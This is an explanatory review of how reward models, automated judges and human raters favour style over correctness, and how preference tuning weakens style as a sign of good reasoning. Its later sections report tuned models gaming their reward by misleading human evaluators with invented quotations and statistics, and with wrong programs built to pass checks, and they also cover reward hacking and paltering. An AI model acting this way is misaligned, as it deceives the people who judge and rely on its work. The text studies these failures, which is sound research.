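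If the reward model also gives 1 point for a correct answer, the weight of every correct reply doubles. Accuracy then rises to 95 percent on easy questions and 46 percent on hard ones.

| Model | Share of replies polished | Accuracy of all replies | Accuracy of polished replies | Accuracy of plain replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 60% | 78% | 42% |
| After a reward for polish | 89% | 60% | 63% | 34% |
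| After a reward for polish and correctness | 89% | 70% | 73% | 50% |

Tuning with both rewards has made the model more polished and more accurate, so someone comparing it with the starting model would see both qualities rise together. But polish in a single reply is now weaker evidence that the answer is right. Before tuning, seeing polish raised the chance of a right answer from 60 to 78 percent, multiplying the odds by 2.4. After tuning, it raises the chance only from 70 to 73 percent, multiplying the odds by 1.13. A plain reply is now slightly stronger evidence of a wrong answer, but only 11 percent of replies are plain.

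### Where the example stops applying

A reward for style alone doesn't change how often the polished replies to any one question are right. It multiplies the weight of every polished reply to that question by the same factor, so the correct share of them stays the same. In the example, the reward instead changed which questions got polished replies, and the share of polished replies that answered easy questions fell from 80 percent to 55 percent. Polish indicated only that a question was easy, so it became less informative only for readers who can't judge difficulty for themselves. Those readers are also likely to need such a sign most.

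If polished replies to a question are more often right than unpolished ones, rewarding polish makes the model more accurate. Suppose that 60 of 100 possible replies to a question are right, and that 72 are polished, of which 48 are right. Multiplying the weight of polished replies by 16 raises accuracy from 60 to 66 percent, because the model now nearly always gives a polished reply. Users benefit from the higher accuracy, but polish is now so common that seeing it raises the estimated chance that a reply is right by less than one percentage point.

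The multiplier cancels only if all polished replies get the same bonus. If the most persuasive wrong answers score higher than correct ones, accuracy on the question can fall. This may have happened in experiments in which tuned models argued more persuasively for wrong answers.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on yes-or-no legal questions, using a style reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and words. The average reply grew from 107 to 193 words, and legal terms became about eleven times as frequent. By the end of training, the reward had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.02).

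Overall accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent, mainly because most replies no longer gave an answer in the required format. Sahoo and Shenk had capped replies at 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and asked for the answer on the last line. As replies grew to fill the limit, the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 percent. Among replies that had one, accuracy was 56 percent before training and 66 percent after. The second figure is based on only about 35 answers, with a 95 percent interval from 49 to 79 percent, so accuracy may not have changed. The model also did little better than chance before training, so it had little reasoning ability to lose.

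Real training only approximates the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states that common reinforcement learning algorithms work with substitutes for the ideal objective. DPO instead uses the formula to replace the reward with the model's own probabilities, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The formula treats each prompt separately, but with either method, a real model has limited capacity and answers all prompts with the same network, so what it learns on one prompt can change its replies to others.

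The source of the reward also matters. The same formula applies to verifiable rewards, which come from checking the answer instead of from a preference score. If tuning in the example multiplied the weight of correct replies by 16 and ignored polish, accuracy would rise to 93 percent and polish would be no more common than before. Polish would also keep nearly all of its diagnostic value, multiplying the odds by 2.25, compared with 2.4 before tuning. Such training avoids the mechanism in the example for tasks with answers that a program can check. However, checking the final answer doesn't establish that the argument for it is sound, and later preference tuning could still make polish nearly universal.

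### Goodhart's law and costly signals

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The worked example fits the causal mechanism best, because difficulty affects both the polish and the accuracy of a reply, so adding polish does not improve accuracy.

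Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan define reward hacking more strictly in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The reward must correlate with the true goal in the starting model's behavior, and optimizing the reward must leave the model worse at that goal than before. The worked example doesn't meet this definition because accuracy never falls. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see no problem, even though readers had lost polish as a useful sign.

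More tuning can also lower the quality of the replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and tuned language models to score well with the smaller ones. The scores the large model gave first rose and then fell as tuning went on. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

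Treating the reward as true quality plus independent noise cannot explain that fall if both are normally distributed, because average quality then still rises with reward. If the two have equal variance, for example, each extra point of reward brings half a point of quality on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, reward and quality can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

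*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. Two are common, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears only 2 percent of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but an irrelevant feature gives it the highest reward. The reward looks sensible on the starting model's replies because it ranks the two common ones correctly and the third is rare. Strong tuning then makes the third reply common.

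Economists describe a related problem with signals. In the theory Michael Spence published in 1973, employers can infer something about ability from a signal such as a degree because able people can get it more easily. If everyone can get it easily, employers can no longer use it to tell who is more able.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs. Before language models were widespread, an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion. To estimate the effect of losing this signal, they simulated a market in which written applications carry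 no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

The change is stronger in scientific papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a detector to separate preprints with AI-assisted abstracts from the rest. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared for present participial clauses, which Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models overuse. The ease of writing with AI can explain why the old relationship would disappear, but not why it would reverse. One possible explanation is that authors with weaker papers relied more on AI, though Kusumegi and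 colleagues caution that their data cannot establish causes.

These studies concern people who use AI to write, not a model's own answers, but the two cases are closely comparable. A tuned model can produce headings and a confident tone as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. The harm depends on what other evidence is available. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer, found that employers responded to less informative cover letters by giving more weight to past work on the site, and found no evidence of a change in overall hiring rates or wages. For someone reading a chatbot's reply, the nearest equivalent to past work is evidence that is hard to produce for a wrong answer, such as a calculation the reader can check.

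## What reward models and automated judges favor

Whether preference tuning makes polish a weaker sign of good reasoning depends on what the reward favors. Researchers can measure this directly by having a reward model score counterfactual pairs of replies. The same test works on automated judges, which developers use to compare models and sometimes to train them.

### Building a counterfactual pair

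The simplest way to measure a preference for length is to compare the average scores of long and short replies in a dataset. But the long replies may also be more accurate or better organized, and this comparison can't separate those advantages from length. Asking a language model to rewrite each reply, changing only its length, removes much of this problem, but the model also makes changes that nobody requested. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, so its rewrite of a misspelled reply may score higher for that reason alone.

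Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, introduced the double rewrite that Bharadwaj and colleagues later used to cancel such side effects. To measure the effect of a positive tone, for example, they turn a positive review into a negative one and back again, then compare the two rewrites, which both have clean spelling. For replies that start with the feature, the estimate is

effect = average of r(second rewrite) − r(first rewrite)

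For replies that start without it, the first rewrite is the one with the feature, so the subtraction goes the other way.

They tested the method on film reviews by estimating how much starting with a vowel changes a review's score from a reward model. It should make no difference. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after a rewrite that made it start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the dataset, the simpler methods' estimates became less accurate as the share of misspelled words grew, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero.

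The proof that the method works assumes that unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. A rewriting model violates the first assumption if it adds new facts whenever it lengthens a reply but doesn't remove facts of equal value when it shortens one. The longer reply about exercise from Bharadwaj and colleagues shows how easily this could happen.

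For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much larger with the simpler dataset comparison than with the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of the dataset comparison.

### Where models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the double rewrite to five features, with 100 questions for each: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They tested four reward models and three automated judges. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were trained on the same public data. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also compared the replies in each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

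The models chose the structured version in 89.5 percent of cases and the verbose version in 60.1 percent. Across the five features, their choice differed from the human majority's 39.4 percent of the time, only modestly better than the 50 percent expected from a coin flip.

The reward models strongly preferred lists, but they disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of the structure pairs, because people usually chose the list too. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time. The automated judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of cases, while people chose it in about half. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

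The training data partly explain these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the four reward models. When only one of the two replies was structured, it won 65.5 percent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4 percent of the time, a much weaker tendency than the reward models later showed. The replies also differed in many other ways, so annotators may have chosen a reply for its content, and the reward model may have learned to associate the win with the jargon.

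To counteract this, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs from comparisons in which neither reply had a given feature. They rewrote the losing reply to include the feature and kept the original winner. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' average conflict with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The reward models had not favored those last two features more than people did, so the extra training made them favor those features too little.

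The standard throughout this audit is human preference, not correctness.

### Correct answers in the wrong style

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers to test whether five reward models still scored a correct answer above an incorrect one after the correct answer's style changed.

For grade-school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues collected an incorrect solution (averaging 184 words), a correct one of similar length (171 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An older reward model, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length. It chose the correct solution much more often when it was padded, apparently because padding raised the score. Several newer reward models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded, and so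 sometimes ranked a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", all five reward models became less accurate at choosing it over a wrong answer, with an average drop of 22.6 percent. They also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged, although the hedge would give readers a useful warning. Tuning a model toward these scores would reward it for dropping hedges from both right and wrong answers, making a confident tone a less reliable sign that an answer is right.

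### Removing a bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining. For hedging, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the reward model on many answers, each in a direct and a hedged version. Just before its final layer, the model represents each reply as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h.
2. Average the hidden states of the hedged answers, and separately those of the direct answers.
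3. Subtract the second average from the first and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents hedging.
4. For any new reply, measure how far its hidden state lies along that direction, which is the dot product p·h, and remove that part: h_new = h − α(p·h)p. With α = 1, the correction removes all of it.
5. Let the final layer compute the score from h_new.

For example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and the score is the first minus half the second. If the direct and hedged versions of the correct answer differ by (−3, 4), then p is (−0.6, 0.8).

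| Reply | Hidden state | Score | Corrected state | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | (4, 1) | 3.5 | (3.04, 2.28) | 1.9 |
| Correct, hedged | (1, 5) | −1.5 | (3.04, 2.28) | 1.9 |
| Wrong, direct | (2, 2) | 1.0 | (2.24, 1.68) | 1.4 |

Before the correction, hedging drops the correct answer below the wrong one. Afterwards, both versions of the correct answer win.

In a real reward model, hedging doesn't change every hidden state in the same way, so some difference remains after the correction. That difference turned out to contain a sign of the reward model's own uncertainty, which the original penalty on hedging had masked. The corrected version preferred direct wording when the reward model could pick the right answer unaided, and hedged wording when it could not.

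A correction can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer and checked whether the label the reward model scored highest matched its accuracy. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation between label and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

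This kind of linear correction mostly worked for length, hedging and the order of answer options, but not for sycophancy. To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right unaided, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The five reward models then favored the wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The linear correction could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A plausible reason is that when the user is right, agreeing is also correct, so the hidden state has no separate direction for undeserved agreement.

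In a second resistant bias, the reward models scored text somewhat higher or lower when it was more typical of one language model, such as a particular Llama or Qwen model, than of others. The correlations between score and typicality averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

Removing a bias does not necessarily make a reward model much better at finding correct answers. When Fein and colleagues used corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, the length correction almost eliminated the link between score and length, but average accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

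Some corrections only replace one kind of error with another. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested several on RM-Bench in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. RM-Bench includes easy pairs of replies, in which the better reply is also the more stylish, and hard pairs, in which the better reply is the plainer. The table gives the accuracy of FsfairX, a reward model from 2024.

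| Version of FsfairX | Easy part | Hard part | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 50% | 71% |
| With a fixed penalty per character | 82% | 60% | 73% |
| With a statistical estimate of length's effect subtracted | 60% | 80% | 71% |

The third version does much better when style is misleading and much worse when style is a good guide to quality. Which version works best in actual use depends on how often the better reply is also the more stylish one, so a benchmark with a fixed mix of pairs can't determine it.

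Shinoda and colleagues propose a more selective method. They find the neurons whose activity most closely tracks five features, such as length and bold type, and hold those neurons at their median values. This avoided most of the loss on the easy part. It helped little on the hard part, where one reward model rose from 46 to 48 percent and FsfairX got slightly worse.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses corrections separately for each dataset, based on how strongly features such as length and confidence affect the scores on it. It doesn't need labels showing which replies are better. On comparisons from real users' votes where style and preference conflicted, it raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 18 percentage points from about 33 percent, which still left them close to chance.

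### Automated judges in 2026

A judge can choose the wrong reply because of its style or because it doesn't know the answer. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark designed to separate these two causes. It uses pairs of replies that people have already compared. For most style features, a language model rewrites the better reply to have less of the feature and the worse reply to have more. The main measure is the share of a judge's originally correct choices that become wrong after the rewrite. The benchmark covers 12 biases, including some unrelated to style, such as the order in which the replies appear.

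The table shows six of the 18 judges and reward models. Its last column gives overall accuracy before and after the changes, calculated from the numbers of choices that changed in each direction.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confidence | Sycophancy | All biases tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 22% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 84% → 82% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 16% | 20% | 6% | 14% | 11% | 83% → 82% |
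| DeepSeek R1 | 23% | 18% | 12% | 9% | 12% | 83% → 78% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 14% | 10% | 15% | 12% | 84% → 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 41% | 35% | 40% | 35% | 69% → 48% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51% | 53% | 68% | 45% | 42% | 66% → 46% |

The main measure overstates the best judges' bias. Claude switched from the right reply to the wrong one 384 times, but it also switched from wrong to right 291 times, even though the changes were designed to favor the wrong reply. Many of its switches may therefore have been close calls. GPT-3.5 switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

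A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs does not show how easily style and identity cues can sway it. Skywork-Reward-V2 and a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI were both about 83 percent accurate on the original pairs, but changes to these cues reversed 11 percent of the first model's correct choices and 23 percent of the second's.

The benchmark's quality check could also hide some bias. To check that rewriting had not changed which reply was better, Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice still matched the original human one. This left 304 of the 500 formatting pairs. Some of the discarded pairs probably had altered content, but in others the formatting may have changed Gemini's choice, and those would have been good tests of other judges.

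There is independent evidence that formatting sways Gemini. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 0 meant no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. On a small sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

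Formatting matters far less when one answer is wrong and the judge can detect the error. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave wrong answers a style that judges favor, removed that style from the correct ones, and measured how often three judges still chose the correct answer.

| What the wrong answer had | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
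| Professional formatting | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Confident wording | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Invented citations and scholarly jargon | 79% | 71% | 51% |

The judges in this study are mostly newer than Soumik's, which may explain part of the difference. Style may also have more influence when the judge has little else to distinguish the replies. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found direct evidence of this in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that gives a probability for each option instead of writing an explanation. In most of their tests, irrelevant cues reversed 30 percent of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 percent of those above 0.9. Close calls may be common in preference tuning, because both replies often come from the same model.

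Citations seem to be an exception. Yin and colleagues drew the questions for both the citation test and the confidence test from TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 was 99 percent accurate on the confidence test, so ignorance of the answers is unlikely to explain most of its mistakes on the citation test. A warning about misleading citations raised Claude's accuracy from 79 to 91 percent and Gemma's from 51 to 75 percent. Asking Claude to review its own verdicts corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes, compared with 62 for the warning. When the review failed, Claude typically noted that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still found its verdict unbiased.

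Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models avoided replies with fake citations, even when those replies were better. The citations were simpler than the combination of institutions, studies and jargon in Yin's test, and some were implausible. A citation could therefore help or hurt a reply depending on how convincing it is.

Lukassen and colleagues also repeated a set of 2024 tests on five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. To exclude random changes, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when a judge saw the same prompt twice. After this correction, swapping the order of the replies changed at most 6 percent of the newer models' verdicts, compared with 37 and 21 percent for the two older ones. All five newer models penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 had rewarded it. The effect of emotional tone had not weakened.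 Padding one reply or rewriting it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the newer models' accuracy from 94–98 percent to 77–84 percent.

In that last result, "accuracy" means preferring the clearer and more coherent of two replies that both reach the right answer. An angry or fearful rewrite could make that reply less clear, and a judge would then be right to change its verdict. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which may mean that the rewrites differed in how much they altered besides the tone. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgments of the same pairs could settle this.

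### Errors that a change of style does not fix

If style were the main reason judges misjudge reasoning, putting every solution into the same style should remove most of the errors. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this with 224 solutions that high-school students had written in real exams. Four judges, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, graded the solutions using a reference answer and a step-by-step marking scheme.

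Even the best judge was at least two points away from the expert's grade on 26 percent of the students' solutions. When a second person graded 50 of them, none of the grades differed from the expert's by that much. The judges did better on AI-written solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was off by at least two points on 13 percent of those, compared with 29 percent of the students' solutions.

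Students write less neatly than language models do, so their style could have caused the difference. Mao and colleagues took 72 student solutions whose grades were off by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. The grades were still off by at least two points in 64 of them. Even this small improvement may overstate the effect of style, because the researchers selected solutions with large grading errors, and some might have received a more accurate grade the second time without being rewritten.

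The kinds of error also suggest the judges had trouble with the mathematics. Mao and colleagues classified 64 of Gemini's large errors. In 26, Gemini misjudged how serious a mistake was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning the student had not supplied. In 20, it was too lenient about logical gaps. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting, so presentation may have contributed.

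The experiment rules out untidy style as the main cause of these errors, but it doesn't test whether a judge would give a bad solution extra points for polish. A marking scheme also gives a judge much more guidance than a request to choose the better of two replies.

### From a biased score to a biased model

An audit of a reward model doesn't show what a language model will learn from it. A double rewrite measures how the score changes when only one feature changes, but the effect of tuning depends on how that feature and the reward vary together across the language model's own replies.

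Some experiments have tested whether a reward model's biases carry over to the language models trained on its scores. Shinoda and colleagues had reward models choose the best and worst of five replies to each of 60,000 prompts, then used those choices to train two language models with DPO. Adding a length penalty to the reward made the trained models' replies 17 to 28 percent shorter, so the reward's treatment of length carried over. Liu and colleagues likewise found that two small language models became less verbose and less sycophantic when trained on a corrected reward instead of the original. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the replies as similar in quality under both rewards.

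The most accurate reward model on a benchmark is not always the best one for training a language model. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model had the best overall accuracy on both reward-model benchmarks. But language models trained on its choices often did no better on tests of general helpfulness than those trained on the choices of corrected reward models with 2 or 7 billion parameters.

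## How style affects people's judgments of replies

Bharadwaj and colleagues judged reward models against people's choices, but people may also misjudge a reply because of its style. Researchers can test this when they know which replies are right. Most moral advice has no answer key, so ratings of it show what people like but not whether the reasoning is good.

### Assertive replies and missed errors

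In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) changed the tone of replies with instructions that the raters never saw. Five models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained everyday tasks. Separate instructions told them to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to answer cautiously as if the topic were unfamiliar, to use technical language, or to use words a child would understand. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each reply from 1 to 5, a second group marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was.

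An instruction to sound cautious can change what a model claims as well as how it sounds, so the three researchers labelled a subset of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rates. They acknowledged that their own labels might be biased. Compared with these labels, crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and they missed more in assertive replies and fewer in cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in replies written without a special instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex wording hardly changed the number of factual errors that crowdworkers reported, although the researchers' labels suggest that complex replies had fewer.

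Asking raters about accuracy separately from overall quality doesn't fully prevent a reply's other qualities from affecting their judgments of its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues showed raters a reply to the wrong prompt beside a reply to the right one. Raters correctly marked the first reply as irrelevant. But they also said it contained more factual errors and contradicted itself more often, although neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression of a reply and then expect to find other faults in it.

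Hosking and colleagues found that replies' rated quality correlated with their assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The correlation with assertiveness could mean that raters reward an assertive tone, that better replies tend to be more assertive, or that raters perceive replies they like as more assertive. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that preference tuning increases assertiveness disproportionately, but the models also differed in many other ways.

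### The same model before and after tuning

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, avoided that difficulty by testing the same model before and after tuning. They used two tasks:

- **Question answering.** Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. An evaluator who had the passage then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students.
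- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. An evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on test cases. The 10 evaluators were students with experience in Python.

Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after tuning. They rated their confidence that each output was correct in steps of 25 percent, and any rating above 50 percent counted as approval.

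The tuning used three rewards. For question answering, one reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots, and another was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, the model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This is a crude check of the result rather than a preference score, but it resembles how people checked programs in a pilot study, where evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

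| Setup | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The false positive rate also rose. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time after tuning, which is worse than chance.

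Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after tuning, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the tuned model. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after tuning. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause is the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

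### What made the wrong outputs convincing

Much of the change was in content rather than style. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the model defended its answer before tuning with a loosely argued paragraph. After tuning, it supported the same answer with invented quotations full of figures for economic benefits in Britain and Australia. An evaluator agreed with the answer, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Precise figures and quotations make a reply sound authoritative, and invented citations also misled the automated judges that Yin and colleagues tested. But invented statistics are also false claims, which remain in the reply even if a reader discounts its tone.

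Tuning also made the model's replies more consistent. Before tuning, they sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made mistakes easy to catch. After tuning, they more often supported the same answer throughout and contained subtler errors about cause and effect. Consistent arguments are normally better than inconsistent ones, so it was reasonable for evaluators to rely on consistency. But it became a less useful sign because tuning made the arguments for wrong answers consistent too.

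In programming, approval rose even though the tuned model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own three to five tests. The tuned model's wrong programs could pass all of these, while the original model's typically failed the first. In one example, the tuned model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the official ones, compared with 58.3 percent for the original model's program. A clearer style would have made the error easier for this evaluator to see.

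*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports changes in both style and content. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of replies received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase. On one benchmark, empty rhetoric and weasel words became more common, but so did unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that the setup was unrealistic and made misleading behavior much more likely.

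Chandna and colleagues found that in both question-answering setups, the reward model never saw the passage during tuning, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it. The model being tuned saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether these shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86 to 89 percent did not. Under these conditions, the model could learn little except how to argue for a guess. When the researchers reran the original code, the tuned models chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

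Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three setups, question answering with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, rewrote the prompts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during tuning, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52 percent to about 50. To find out which change mattered, they kept the newer model and prompts but removed the full passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the passage.

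Chandna and colleagues had fewer criticisms of the programming result. The training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

In a longer version of the critique, Wen's team replies that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because the project was a "model organism", a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They say they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate human judges who have no time to read a long article. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may do the same. They also stress that they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna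 and colleagues object that Wen's paper did not mention the shortened passages or the missing context.

The human results are still a valid measurement. The evaluators had the passages, and they accepted more wrong answers after tuning. The study shows that training a model to be convincing, without checking whether it is right, can make people worse at judging it. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary preference tuning, where the model and the reward model can usually see the relevant text. The flat accuracy on question answering is especially uninformative, since the model rarely had the information it needed to improve.

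Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study in their corrected experiment, so they could not tell whether the remaining wrong answers, 28 percent of the total, had become more convincing. They accept the general argument that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. They question how strong the effect is when developers train on annotators' judgments in the usual way.

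### Length, trust and error detection

Later experiments studied length more directly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o answer exam or trivia questions. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer, then asked it to explain the answer. The researchers then showed the questions and explanations to 301 people, who estimated the chance that each answer was right.

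Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations, but style may not be the only reason. The researchers had selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63 percent of them correctly. Participants who were used to more reliable answers might have guessed too high whatever the style of the explanations.

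A second experiment gives better evidence about style. The models wrote explanations of three different lengths, each opening with words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models had chosen their answers before writing the explanations, so a longer explanation did not mean the model had done more work to find the answer.

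Participants also paid attention to hedging, which could help them. When the wording of explanations matched the model's own probability, with uncertain wording for uncertain answers, participants estimated accuracy better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues had to create this match themselves. Preference tuning may work against it, because Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalize hedging.

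A longer reply could also help readers by giving them more reasoning to check. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (*Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, 2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions adapted from a critical-thinking test. In seven answers, the researchers had replaced the final conclusion with a wrong one and left the reasoning before it unchanged. The table shows their statistical model's estimates, with 95 percent intervals.

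| Length of the answer | Participants rejected a wrong answer | Participants accepted a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

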